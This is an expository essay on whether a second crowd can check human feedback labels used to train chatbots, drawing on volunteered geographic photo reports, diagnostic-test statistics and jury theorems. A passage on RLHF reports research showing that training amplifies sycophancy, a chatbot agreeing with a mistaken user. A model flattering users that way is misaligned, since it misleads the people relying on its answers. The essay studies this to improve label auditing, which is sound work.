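# Can a second crowd check human feedback labels? Lessons from verifying volunteers' photo reports

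## Photo reports, feedback labels and the idea of a second judgement

Volunteered geographic information (VGI) is information about places that members of the public contribute although it is not their job. The best-known example is OpenStreetMap, a map of the world that volunteers draw and correct. Other projects collect sightings of plants and animals, reports of floods, or readings of river levels. *Assuring the Quality of Volunteered Geographic Information* (Goodchild and Li, 2012) notes that VGI is nearly free and often arrives much sooner than official agencies' data, but carries no assurance of quality.

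Companies that build AI models also collect judgements in bulk from people they cannot watch at work. They show a person two chatbot answers and ask which is better. The recorded choice is a feedback label, and the company trains its models on these labels. A wrong label looks just like a right one, much as a volunteer's wrong river level does. Some VGI projects deal with this by asking other people to judge the volunteer's photograph afresh.

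### From the riverbank to the database

A photo report is a volunteer's claim about a place, submitted with a photograph. In CrowdWater, for example, volunteers report on streams through a phone app. According to the project's *App Manual*, the first visitor to a spot faces the opposite bank, square to the current, and photographs the stream with a fixed object in view, such as a boulder or a bridge pillar. The visitor then drags a picture of a measuring staff onto the photograph and sizes it so that the zero mark sits at the present waterline. Nobody installs anything at the river. The phone supplies the coordinates, the visitor corrects them if they are wrong, and the spot goes onto the map.

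Suppose a second volunteer walks past three weeks later, after rain, opens the spot in the app, finds the boulder and takes a new photograph. The volunteer decides that the water would now reach two marks up the staff and saves that class. The new record contains a place, a time, a class on a ten-step scale and a picture. Goodchild and Li write the basic item of geographic information as a triple, $\langle x, Z, z(x)\rangle$: a location $x$ (with a time, where time matters), a property $Z$, and the value $z(x)$ of that property there. Here $x$ is one bend of the stream on one afternoon, $Z$ is the water level and $z(x)$ is class 2. The stream had an actual level that afternoon, even if the volunteer misread it.

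The second judgement takes place in an online game, described in *The CrowdWater game* (Strobl, Etter and colleagues, 2019). The app sends the new photograph and the original one to the game, where players compare the two and choose a class themselves. These players are re-judges, people who judge the same evidence again to check the first judgement. Because they never see the stream, they can't use anything the volunteer noticed on the bank that isn't in the photographs. Reports that arrive without a picture, which make up under 3% of the total, cannot enter the game.

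### Three ways to check a volunteer

Showing the picture to more people is one option among several. Goodchild and Li sort the methods into crowd-sourcing, social and geographic approaches.

The crowd-sourcing approach relies on a group to catch the errors of an individual. In software this idea is called "Linus's Law", which holds that with enough people looking, somebody will spot every bug. Goodchild and Li cite some evidence for it in maps. In work by Haklay and colleagues on OpenStreetMap, the position of a feature grew more accurate as more people edited it, up to about 13 editors, after which further editors made no visible difference. Goodchild and Li also give a counterexample. In 2009 a contributor to Wikimapia, a site where volunteers describe places, attached the name, address and description of one Californian golf club to a different course about two kilometres away. The entry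 was still wrong more than two years later, although the area is fairly populous. Few people with the local knowledge had looked at it, and the contributor, who had made more than 40,000 contributions, held a rank on the site that may have discouraged others from questioning the entry.

The social approach ranks trusted people above the other contributors, as moderators. In Google's MapMaker, volunteers proposed changes and employees made the final decision. *A taxonomy of quality assessment methods for volunteered and crowdsourced geographic information* (Degrossi, Porto de Albuquerque and colleagues, 2018) mentions a Brazilian flood platform whose administrator marks each report as checked or unchecked.

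The geographic approach compares a claim with what is already known about the place. Someone once pinned a photograph of "Joe's Café" to a spot in a park beside the Santa Barbara Mission, where there are no businesses. A rule about businesses in parks would have been enough to flag it. Firms that maintain road maps use hundreds of such rules. For example, an off-ramp has to leave the freeway at a small angle and in the direction of traffic.

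All three have rough counterparts for feedback labels. A developer's own staff can overrule a rater, as in the social approach. A program can sometimes serve the same purpose as a geographic rule. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on training models from human feedback, gives the example of an instruction to answer entirely in lowercase, which code can verify at no cost. But there is no rulebook for deciding which of two explanations is clearer, and staff time is scarce, so the crowd is the only check available for much of the data.

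"Crowd checking" can mean that several people report the same event or that several people review one report. If five people in different streets report the same flood, their agreement strengthens the claim because each saw the water for themselves and had a separate chance to be wrong. People who review a single photograph of the flood all share whatever is wrong with the photograph. The CrowdWater game is this second kind of check, with many players reviewing one volunteer's report. If the volunteer stood at the wrong bend of the river, fifty players may agree on a water level and all be misled, whereas another walker at the right bend would probably expose the mistake. Any scheme in which a new person looks again at a feedback label is also a review of one report.

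Reviewing labels does have one advantage over reviewing photo reports. The original rater worked from text on a screen, not from a scene on a riverbank, so a second judge can see everything the rater saw if the developer kept the text.

### From two answers to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get a wine stain out of a wool jumper. The chatbot produces answer A, which is short and sound, and answer B, which is longer and friendlier but recommends boiling water. A rater, the person who gives the original label, reads both and picks B.

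The form of the question varies. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early Claude models used an eight-point scale with no tie allowed, while OpenAI has shown pairs of answers to ordinary ChatGPT users. In practice, nearly everyone reduces the response to one "chosen" answer and one "rejected" answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the next steps. If several raters saw the same pair, the developer combines their choices, for instance by majority vote. The developer then uses the results to train a reward model, which scores outputs to predict which ones people will prefer. Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot on the labels directly, so the labels are just as important.

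The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into ratings. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of the two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The rater's choice of B therefore slightly raises B's score and lowers A's. It also raises the scores of answers similar to B and lowers those of answers similar to A, but by less.

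### Why a consistent error does more harm than a random one

One bad label about wool hardly matters. What matters is whether the other bad labels lean the same way.

If 70% of careful raters would choose A from a pair and one label in ten flips by accident, the recorded share for A becomes $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$. A still leads by a smaller margin, and more labels will make that lead easier to see. The accidents do not favour any particular kind of answer.

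Now let the errors lean. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suppose that a fraction $f$ of labels come from raters whose working conditions shift their probability of preferring some type of answer by $\delta$. If the undisturbed probability is $p_0$, the data will show

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta,$$

and no quantity of further labels collected in the same way will shrink $f\delta$. With a fifth of labels affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. In Bradley–Terry scores that is a lead of about 0.12, which looks negligible. But training the chatbot multiplies the effect. Developers normally penalise the chatbot for drifting too far from its starting point, and if $\lambda$ is the strength of that penalty, then at the ideal end of training the odds of the favoured answer over its rival change by a factor of $\exp(0.12/\lambda)$.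 With $\lambda$ at 0.1, to pick a number, the odds more than triple.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose their figures for illustration. They hypothesise that distressed raters reward emotional reassurance, but nobody has yet measured this in preference data. The arithmetic is the same whatever the cause, and there is better evidence on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user who is mistaken. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that light training pressure increases sycophancy if the reward model, on average, scores agreeing with a false belief above correcting it. They trace this gap to raters who like to see the user agreed with. They also find that the size of the change depends on the model before training, because training has little to amplify if the model almost never agrees with the false belief. In their computational experiments,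 such reward gaps were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration.

The harm from label errors also depends on which labels are wrong. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models on a public preference dataset after deliberately swapping some of the "chosen" and "rejected" answers. Swaps did more harm on close pairs, where the choice was nearly a toss-up, than on clear-cut ones. With 30% of labels swapped, all of them on the closest pairs, the smaller model reversed its preference on 40% of pairs. Swapping the same number of clear-cut pairs reversed 23%. Swapping half of all labels at random, which leaves no information in them, reversed 44%.

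Worse, a developer may see little sign of the problem. Reward models are usually tested on accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model ranks the chosen answer higher. When Wu swapped 10% of labels at random, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, a drop that few people would investigate. To find bad labels, a developer therefore probably has to inspect the labels themselves.

Asking the original raters to confirm their choices may not help much either. Wu gave 50 people a standard labelling task and, on four trials each, showed them the answer they had rejected as though they had chosen it, then asked them to justify the choice. They missed 91% of the swaps. The page did not show the two answers side by side, which made the swaps harder to notice, but the result is still a fair reason to have someone else check the labels.

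### Correcting every item, or auditing a sample

A second judgement can be used to correct data or to measure how much of it is wrong. The CrowdWater game is meant to correct volunteers' reports. Given enough votes, every photograph gets a value from the players that can replace the volunteer's. An audit is meant to estimate how much of a finished batch is wrong. The auditor draws a sample from the batch and asks other people to judge those items again. The items outside the sample stay as they were, but the estimate helps the owner of the data decide whether to use the batch, send it back or retrain the people who made it.

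Goodchild and Li find both habits in traditional mapping agencies, which control quality while they compile a map and afterwards document it by comparing a sample with a better source. Agencies have not always considered a sample enough for volunteers' data. *VGI Quality Control* (2015), by Fonte, Bastin and colleagues, reports on 26 European mapping agencies, of which 13 had worked with VGI. Those that collected it insisted that their own experts check every contribution, and the only procedure they ruled out was letting the crowd check itself, even though many of them judged more than 80% of contributions useful. Their position makes sense for an official map, where a single wrong road can mislead drivers, but less so for a training set of a million labels, where no single entry matters much and expert review would be far too expensive.

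Goodchild and Li point out that sampling has a weakness too, because the world is uneven and a result from one set of checked places may not hold elsewhere. Labels are also uneven. An error rate of 10% could come from scattered slips or from a steady preference for flattery, and an auditor who reports only the rate cannot tell a developer which.

People who run labelling projects would find all of this familiar. Coyne lists two common ways of validating labels: comparing them with "gold" answers that the designers supply, and measuring how often raters agree with each other. But much of this work is not public. Lambert describes the collection of preference data as the most opaque part of modern post-training, with contracts that often forbid its release. Geographers have published far more about what happens when one group of strangers checks another's work. How much of their research applies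 to labelling depends on how similar the two cases are.

| | Photo report | Feedback label |
|---|---|---|
| Who contributes? | A member of the public who went to the place | A rater, usually a contractor or crowdworker, sometimes an ordinary user |
| What can a second person still see? | The photograph, but not the scene as it was | The prompt and both answers in full, if the developer kept them |
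| Is there a correct answer? | Yes, for a water level or a species | Sometimes, as with sums or code; often not, as with poems or tone |
| Who pays? | Usually nobody pays the volunteer; CrowdWater awards points and badges | The developer, often through a vendor; Lambert puts a typical contract at about $500,000 |
| Who made the content? | The volunteer, with a camera pointed at a real place | A model |

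The row on evidence favours feedback labels. The other rows mostly count against them, and the row on correct answers is the most serious, because Goodchild and Li limit their methods to facts that other people could replicate and exclude opinion. Payment and authorship are less obvious problems, but both can give the rater and the second judge the same reasons to be wrong. Geographic projects check volunteers' photographs by having other people judge them afresh. The question is whether the same check can be run on a sample of feedback labels and show a developer how far to trust the rest.

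## What a second judgement can measure, and what shared error does to it

Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 labels from a finished batch and has a new person judge each pair of answers again. This gives the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which both people chose the same answer. The developer wants to know label accuracy, the share of labels that are correct. The two numbers differ because the new judges also make mistakes. Calculating accuracy from the agreement rate takes some algebra and an assumption about where the mistakes fall. It also requires every pair to have a correct answer, as with arithmetic or coding problems.

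### From agreement to accuracy

Call label accuracy $a$ and the re-judge's accuracy $c$. With only two options, people can agree by both being right or by both being wrong. If their errors are independent, so that a rater's mistake on a pair makes a mistake by the re-judge no more likely, they are both right with probability $ac$ and both wrong with probability $(1-a)(1-c)$. The agreement rate is the sum:

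$$A = ac + (1-a)(1-c).$$

Suppose the raters are right 75% of the time and the re-judges 85%. They are both right on 63.75% of pairs and both wrong on 3.75%, so the agreement rate $A$ is 67.5%. An auditor who assumed the re-judges were always right would report 67.5% as the label accuracy, 7.5 points too low. The same assumption also distorts estimates in medicine. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated five imperfect tests for an infection and analysed the data as though one of them never erred. This made the others look at least 10% worse at correctly identifying healthy people than they were.

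The remedy is to solve the equation for $a$:

$$a = \frac{A + c - 1}{2c - 1}.$$

With $A = 0.675$ and $c = 0.85$ this gives $0.525/0.7 = 0.75$, as it should.

The auditor has to estimate $c$ separately, normally by mixing in known-answer items, whose correct answers are already on file. An error in $c$ changes the result. If the re-judges are 85% accurate but the auditor believes they are 90% accurate, the estimate drops to 72%. If the auditor believes they are 80% accurate, the estimate rises to 79%. Known-answer items that are easier than the rest of the batch will therefore make $c$ look too high and the raters look worse than they are.

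The estimate is also subject to sampling error. With a sample of 1,000, an agreement rate of 67.5% has a margin of error of about 2.9 percentage points either way, at the usual 95% confidence. Dividing by $2c - 1$, here 0.7, widens the margin to about 4 points for label accuracy. With less accurate re-judges the margin grows quickly, reaching about 15 points for the same sample size at $c = 0.6$. At $c = 0.5$ the re-judges do no better than chance, and the formula can't be used because it would divide by zero.

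Even a sound estimate for the batch is weak evidence about any single label. In the example, the rater was right in 35% of the disagreements, so an auditor who overturned every disputed label would replace some correct labels with wrong ones.

### When both people make the same mistake

The rater in the earlier example preferred the friendly but wrong advice about the wool jumper. A re-judge may well like friendly answers too and know just as little about wool. If so, the re-judge is more likely to be wrong on the same pairs the rater got wrong, and the auditor will count their agreement as confirmation.

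To put a size on this, score each person 1 for a wrong judgement and 0 for a right one. The covariance $k$ of the two scores is the amount by which the share of pairs that both people get wrong exceeds the share that independence predicts:

$$k = P(\text{both wrong}) - (1-a)(1-c).$$

Each person still makes the same number of mistakes, so if the share of pairs that both get wrong rises by $k$, the share that only one gets wrong falls by $2k$ and the share that both get right rises by $k$. Agreement therefore rises by $2k$. *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) makes this adjustment for pairs of medical tests. With $k = 0.05$, the example changes as follows.

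| | Independent errors | Shared error, $k = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63.75% | 68.75% |
| Only the rater wrong | 21.25% | 16.25% |
| Only the re-judge wrong | 11.25% | 6.25% |
| Both wrong | 3.75% | 8.75% |
| Agreement rate | 67.5% | 77.5% |
| Label accuracy from the formula | 75% | 89% |
| True label accuracy | 75% | 75% |

The estimate is too high by $2k/(2c-1)$, which is 14 points here. With 1,000 pairs the auditor would report a range of roughly 86% to 93%, and a larger sample would only narrow the range around the wrong value. An estimate above 100% would reveal the error, but in this example that doesn't happen until $k$ reaches nearly 0.09.

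A value of 0.05 means that the re-judge is wrong on 35% of the pairs that the rater got wrong, compared with 15% of all pairs. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means they always coincide.

Some of that can come simply from a mix of easy and hard items. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with both people right 95% of the time, and on the hard half the rater is right 55% of the time and the re-judge 75%. Their overall accuracies are still 75% and 85%, and their errors are independent within each half. But $k$ over the whole batch is 0.02, and the formula gives 81% for the rater's accuracy. Dendukuri and Joseph describe a medical version, in which a heavier infection is easier for two different tests to detect. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) mention a language example, in which annotators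 marking names in text tended to miss the same difficult ones.

Two people can make the same error even if they judge separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to think that votes are statistically independent because the voters have not influenced each other. Voters who never meet can still share evidence, concepts and methods, and anything that misleads one will tend to mislead the rest. With feedback labels, the written guidelines are a likely source of shared error, since raters and re-judges usually work from the same ones.

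A second judgement is worse at catching shared biases than accidental errors, which is awkward for an audit of training data. If a rater's mouse slips, the re-judge is unaffected, so the error shows up as disagreement. But a general liking for flattery or length will probably affect both people, so the count misses some of the resulting errors. These are the errors a developer has most reason to fear, because reinforcement learning amplifies errors that lean one way far more than accidental ones.

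### Too many unknowns

An auditor cannot work out $k$ from the same data. The agreement rate is a single number, and both $a$ and $k$ remain unknown even after the auditor has estimated $c$ from known-answer items. The 77.5% agreement in the table fits a label accuracy of 89% with no shared error, 82% with $k = 0.025$, or 75% with $k = 0.05$. Label accuracy could be as low as 62.5%, if every mistake the re-judge makes falls on a label that is also wrong. Judging more pairs would not distinguish these cases, because they all produce the same agreement rate.

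An auditor who looks at which option each person chose, and not just at whether they matched, has more numbers to work with but also more unknowns. Dendukuri and Joseph work through the case of 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada whom doctors had tested for a parasitic worm in two ways. The stool examination was positive for 40 people and the blood test for 125. The four possible combinations of results supply three independent proportions, but there are at least five unknowns: how many people have the worm, how often each test detects it, and how often each test clears a healthy person. The true infection rate could have been 25%, with a very large number of false positives from the blood test, or 77%, with the stool test missing most cases. Allowing for shared error among the sick and among the healthy raises the number of unknowns to seven, so *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental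 value of a diagnostic test* calls for outside information on at least four of them. Dendukuri and Joseph get estimates by adding expert opinion about the tests, but they warn that this opinion would still affect the answer even with an infinite sample.

Many labelling projects report Cohen's kappa, $\kappa = (A - C)/(1 - C)$, which corrects the agreement rate $A$ for $C$, the rate at which two people would agree by luck given how often each picks each option. Kappa does not correct for shared error. If both people pick each option half the time, $C$ is 0.5, and the shared mistakes in the table raise kappa from 0.35 to 0.55 although the labels are no better.

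Agreement still gives an upper limit on label accuracy, as long as $k$ is not negative and the auditor has $c$ about right. Low agreement is therefore strong evidence that the labels are inaccurate, though shared error may account for much of a good result. Comparisons between batches are also fairly reliable. If agreement falls from 77.5% on one month's labels to 70.5% on the next month's, and neither the re-judges' accuracy nor the amount of shared error has changed, label accuracy has fallen by ten points, whatever it was to begin with. To learn $k$, the auditor needs a better source than the crowd for some of the pairs that both people judged, which is the idea behind a two-stage sample.

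### More votes on each item

Many projects collect several second judgements per item and take the majority. The classic argument for doing so is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every judge has the same chance of being right, that chance exceeds one half, and the judges err independently, then the majority's chance of being right rises with the number of judges (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. Under these conditions, if single re-judges are 85% accurate, the majority of three is 94% accurate and the majority of five is 97% accurate.

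An audit gains less from extra votes on the same pairs than from votes on new ones. Five votes on each of 1,000 pairs would cut the margin of error on label accuracy from about 4 points to about 3. Using the same 5,000 judgements on 5,000 different pairs would cut it to under 2. Extra votes are more useful for correcting individual items, and then the margin of the vote matters. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 independent judges who are each right 70% of the time. Before they vote, their majority has a 93.8% chance of being right. If the vote comes out 8 to 6, the chance is 84.5%, exactly the same as if only two judges had voted and agreed.

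All of these figures need independence, and without it extra votes lose value fast. Suppose that any two judges' errors have correlation $r$, and write $v$ for the variance of a single judge's error score. The average score of $n$ judges then has variance

$$\frac{v}{n}\big(1 + (n-1)r\big),$$

whereas $n$ independent judges would have $v/n$. So $n$ correlated judges are worth as much as this number of independent ones:

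$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

Fifteen votes at $r = 0.2$ are equivalent to 3.9 independent votes. As $n$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/r$, so at this correlation no crowd is worth more than five independent judges. The formula comes from survey sampling. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached the same general conclusion about experts and other sources whose errors are correlated.

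The best recent measurements concern AI models used as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 items from a language-understanding test to nine models from seven developers, and took the majority choice of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. Their majority was right on 72% of items, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli found a similar effective number, 2.0, on 1,000 preference pairs, the kind of item that matters for feedback labels. In *SynthAVE* (2026),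 a project that labels online shop listings, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 votes, although the panel did better than each of its members.

People seem to do better. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. This estimate probably overstates how independent the labels are, because the correct answers came from a vote of the same 100 people, so any mistake that most of them made would have counted as correct.

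The effective number is only a rough guide to a majority's accuracy. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) cites work by Kaniovski showing that judges with the same individual accuracy and the same correlation can produce majorities of very different accuracy. For example, 15 judges might each be right 90% of the time on half the items and guess on the other half. Each is then right 70% of the time overall, and their majority is right on 75% of items. Another 15 judges might each be right 77% of the time on nine-tenths of the items, but only 10% of the time on the remaining tenth, where something misleads them. Each is again right 70% of the time overall, but their majority is right on 89% of items. The correlation between judges is 0.19 in both cases.

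The misled panel is more accurate, but its remaining errors are much harder to find. A careful auditor can spot guessing because the votes split, whereas judges who are misled nearly all give the same wrong answer, and adding votes makes the wrong majority more certain. Dietrich and List (2004) prove a general version of this in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. As a jury grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually less than 1. The result applies to people re-judging one photograph or one chatbot answer, because they all see the same evidence.

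### Grading the judges without an answer key

With three judges it becomes possible, in principle, to do without known-answer items. The agreement formula can take a tidier form,

$$2A - 1 = (2a - 1)(2c - 1),$$

and each pair among three judges supplies one such equation, which makes three equations for three unknown accuracies. Say a rater agrees with each of two re-judges on 67.5% of items and the re-judges agree with each other on 74.5%. Then $(2a-1)^2 = 0.35 \times 0.35 / 0.49 = 0.25$, so $a$ is 75%, and similar sums put both re-judges at 85%. (The equations would fit equally well if everyone were wrong as often as they now seem right, so one has to assume that the judges beat chance.)

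Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, used this kind of reasoning to build a general method for cases where doctors' records of the same patient disagreed. The calculation starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's choice on each item. It scores each judge against them, separately for each possible true answer, since a judge may spot some things better than others. It then estimates how probable each answer is for each item, giving more weight to judges who scored well. It uses those probabilities to score the judges again, and repeats the two steps until the figures barely change.

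The result can overrule a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which 20% of items belong to category 1 and the rest to category 2. Two judges put an item in category 1, but they wrongly put 40% and 30% of category 2 items there. A third judge, who recognises 90% of category 1 items, says category 2. Multiplying the rates together gives category 1 a probability of 11%. The method can also learn from a biased judge if the bias is consistent, and it can identify a spammer, whose answers have no connection with the truth, and give those answers no weight.

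The standard method cannot recognise a mistake that most judges share. It assumes that, for a given true answer, judges err independently of one another and each judge has the same error rates on every item. Suppose that on some pairs most people prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. The provisional answers for those pairs are then wrong, so judges who chose the flattering answer score well, while the few who chose the correct one score badly and get less weight in the next round.

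In the three-judge example, if the true accuracies stay at 75% for the rater and 85% for each re-judge, but the re-judges share errors with each other ($k = 0.05$) and not with the rater, the re-judges' agreement with each other rises to 84.5%. The equations then estimate the re-judges' accuracy at 92% and the rater's at 71%. Torrance (1994), in a thesis on medical tests, describes how observers who share errors usually look better than they are, while any independent observer among them looks worse. A developer who hired all the re-judges from one vendor could therefore blame good raters. If all three people share errors equally, the estimates are too high for everyone, and the rater's is 83%.

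Real data support this. For Kohli's nine models, the Dawid–Skene method was right on 70.7% of items, slightly less often than a plain majority vote. In *Limitations of majority agreement in crowdsourced image interpretation*, Salk, Sturn and colleagues (2016) compared volunteers with experts on images of farmland. They found it hard to see how any such procedure could correct the label of an item on which the crowd is confidently wrong.

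In *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, Spencer (2008) collects cases where the truth later became known. In one, 666 people took three hearing tests, and a latent class model estimated that the first test raised a false alarm for 12.9% of those with normal hearing. A reliable reference test showed that the rate was 40.1%. Spencer, building on a result by Uebersax, explains that fitting the model in effect defines the hidden "true" categories to make the estimated errors as small as possible. These categories are the ones that best account for the agreement between tests, and they need not match what the researchers set out to measure.

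Another of Spencer's cases is closer to feedback labels, because the judges were people with a motive to answer falsely. A survey asked 954 graduates of the University of Maryland, in three different wordings, whether they had ever received a D or an F. A graduate who hides a bad grade in one answer will presumably hide it in the others, so the three answers will agree. From that agreement, the model estimated that only 2.1% of those with a bad grade had denied it on the first question, while the registrar's records showed that 26.2% had.

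## Controlled tests of volunteers re-judging photographs

Geographers have tested second judgements of photographs by having experts check who was right. The results of the two fullest tests seem to conflict. In the CrowdWater game, players who disagreed with a volunteer's river level were usually right. In Cropland Capture, where volunteers looked for farmland in satellite images and ground photographs, the majority was wrong on more than a fifth of the images that experts examined. Much of the difference probably comes from which images the experts looked at.

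### How the CrowdWater game works

Each round of the game has twelve pairs of photographs. Only the original photograph in each pair has the virtual staff gauge, the project's name for the measuring staff added on the phone. To choose a class for the later photograph, the player looks for a feature that appears in both, such as a rock or the edge of a wall.

The project has no answer key, so once 15 different people have voted on a picture, the median of their votes becomes its approved class. Strobl, Etter and colleagues (2020) explain in *Training citizen scientists through an online game developed for data quality control* that eight of the twelve pairs in a round already have an approved class and four do not. For those eight, a player earns six points for matching the median, four for a neighbouring class and nothing for an answer further off. For the other four, every answer earns three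 points. The pairs come in random order, so players cannot tell which ones have an approved class until they have voted. Reporting a picture as unusable also earns three points, so somebody who reports all twelve gets 36 points out of a possible 60, too few to win a round. At the end, the player sees every picture again with its approved class. The monthly winners receive small prizes.

Players earn points for agreeing with the median of other players' votes, which may differ from the true water level. This gives them a reason to guess what others will say, as similar rewards do for paid raters. Guessing is easy because 46% of the pictures with enough votes fall into class zero, meaning the water is as high as in the original photograph. Strobl and colleagues suggest that some players may have chosen zero when a picture was too dark to read.

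### What the players got right

By the end of February 2019, 153 people had compared 33,176 pairs, and 841 pictures had reached 15 votes. The median player classified 12 pictures, and the 58 who played more than two rounds cast 96% of the votes. For each picture, Strobl and colleagues averaged the votes after removing the most extreme ones and compared the average with the class the volunteer had submitted from the riverbank.

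| Gap between the players' average and the volunteer's class | Share of pictures |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Half a class | 27% |
| One class | 20% |
| More than one class | 10% |

They do not count a gap of half a class as an error. A river often stands on the boundary between two classes, and the volunteer has to pick one, but the players' votes can split between the two. That leaves 252 pictures, or 30%, on which the volunteer, the players or both were wrong.

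Strobl and Etter then judged these 252 pictures themselves, first separately, then together where they differed. They found that the players' average was correct in 60% of cases and closer to the truth in another 14%, while the volunteer's class was correct in 8% and closer in 1%. In another 8%, the right answer was midway between the two, and in the other 9%, the players should have reported the picture instead of classifying it. When the players and the volunteer disagreed, the players did better about eight times as often. This is good evidence that a second crowd can correct individual mistakes, even though the players never saw the river.

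An earlier field survey by the same research group gives some indication of how much players lose by seeing only a photograph. The group had asked 517 passers-by at ten streams to judge the water level using a printed reference picture. Their errors had much the same spread as the players' errors. In both groups, more than 48% chose the right class and fewer than 3% were more than two classes off. However, the "right" class in the game is the players' own average, so the comparison shows that players differ from one another about as much as passers-by err, and it would not reveal a mistake that most players made.

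Strobl and colleagues took 246 pictures with at least 30 votes each and repeatedly drew random subsets of the votes. The average of 15 votes came within 0.2 of a class of the full average for 89% of pictures, rising to 90% with 16 votes and 95% with 20. They decided to keep the threshold of 15 votes and to retire pictures after 50 votes instead of 100. An organiser can use these figures to judge when more votes from the same crowd will stop changing the average. But if most players misread a gauge in the same way, the average settles on the wrong class just as quickly, because 15 votes with shared errors carry only as much information as far fewer independent votes.

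### The pictures nobody checked

The experts examined all 252 pictures on which the volunteer and the players disagreed, but none of the 589 on which they agreed. The experts therefore did not count any errors that the volunteer and the players shared.

Leaving aside the unusable pictures, the volunteers were wrong on about 209 of the disputed ones, or 25% of all 841, and the players were wrong on about 78, or 9%. If both groups were also wrong on one in ten of the agreed pictures, each would have 59 more errors, raising the volunteers' error rate to 32% and the players' to 16%. The players' rate would nearly double because they made few errors on the disputed pictures. One in ten is a guess, since the study has no data on errors among the agreed pictures.

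The experts could also have checked a small random sample of the agreed pictures. If 5% of those were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 with no errors would be $0.95^{60}$, or about 4.6%. Finding no errors in 60 pictures would therefore have made a rate of shared errors above 5% unlikely, and the check would have taken a quarter of the work that the experts put into the disputed pictures. Anyone auditing feedback labels will also be tempted to use specialists only for disagreements. Such an audit can show which side is usually right when the two disagree, but it cannot measure the overall accuracy of either side.

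The choice of experts is also a weakness. Strobl and Etter had helped to build the game and presumably hoped it would work. Their answer options named the two sources ("the mean game vote was correct", for example), so they probably knew which value came from the players. They also worked from the same photographs, so a picture that misled the players may well have misled them too.

In *Quality and timing of crowd-based water level class observations*, Etter, Strobl and colleagues (2020) compared volunteers' app reports at nine places with levels measured by instruments nearby on the same stream. They call the results encouraging, and found the app reports better than those that passers-by left on paper forms at 12 other sites. The study tested the reports made on the riverbank, but not the corrections players make to them.

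The two groups also overlapped. Of the 36 players who answered a survey, 67% also used the app, through which the project had advertised the game, as well as among colleagues, friends and family. Most of those who did both thought the game had taught them how to place a gauge, and Strobl and colleagues describe the players as training each other through the score. This helps a project that wants better reports but is a drawback for an audit, because people who learn from each other can pick up the same bad habits, and the checkers will then approve mistakes they would make themselves. A developer who recruits re-judges from the original raters takes the same risk.

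### A confident majority in Cropland Capture

Cropland Capture ran from November 2013 to May 2014. Volunteers saw an image with a red box and answered yes, no or maybe to whether the box contained any cropland at all. More than 2,700 people gave about 4.5 million ratings of some 165,000 images. As in CrowdWater, scoring depended on the crowd's own answers. If at least 80% of the yes-or-no answers for an image agreed, a volunteer gained a point for matching them and lost one for contradicting them. On more divided images, both yes and no earned a point. Answering "maybe" did not affect the score.

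Salk and colleagues had two remote-sensing specialists independently classify 343 images, including some that volunteers had found easy and agreed on. The rest had received many "maybe" answers, had split the vote, or had led the best-scoring volunteers to disagree with the majority or with each other. The specialists gave the same answer on 66.5% of the images. On 26.5%, one said "maybe" while the other chose yes or no, and on 7%, one said yes and the other no. They then reviewed the doubtful cases with a third person and concluded that about a quarter of the 343 images were impossible to classify from the picture.

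The volunteers' majority disagreed with the specialists on 22% of the images. This does not estimate the rate for the whole game, because hard images made up a much larger share of the sample than of the game. On images that the specialists found moderately hard or difficult, 49% of individual volunteers' answers disagreed with the specialists, about what coin-tossing would produce. Even on the easy images, 23% of answers disagreed.

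Salk and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an organiser can tell from the votes alone which images are hard. They found that this is possible to some extent. Volunteers disagreed more about images that divided the specialists, and they answered "maybe" on 10.5% of views of impossible images, compared with 3% for easy ones. But the votes made the images look easier than they were. Agreement exceeded 90% on about four-fifths of the images in the game, and volunteers mostly answered "no" even when a picture showed only cloud or was blank because a download had failed.

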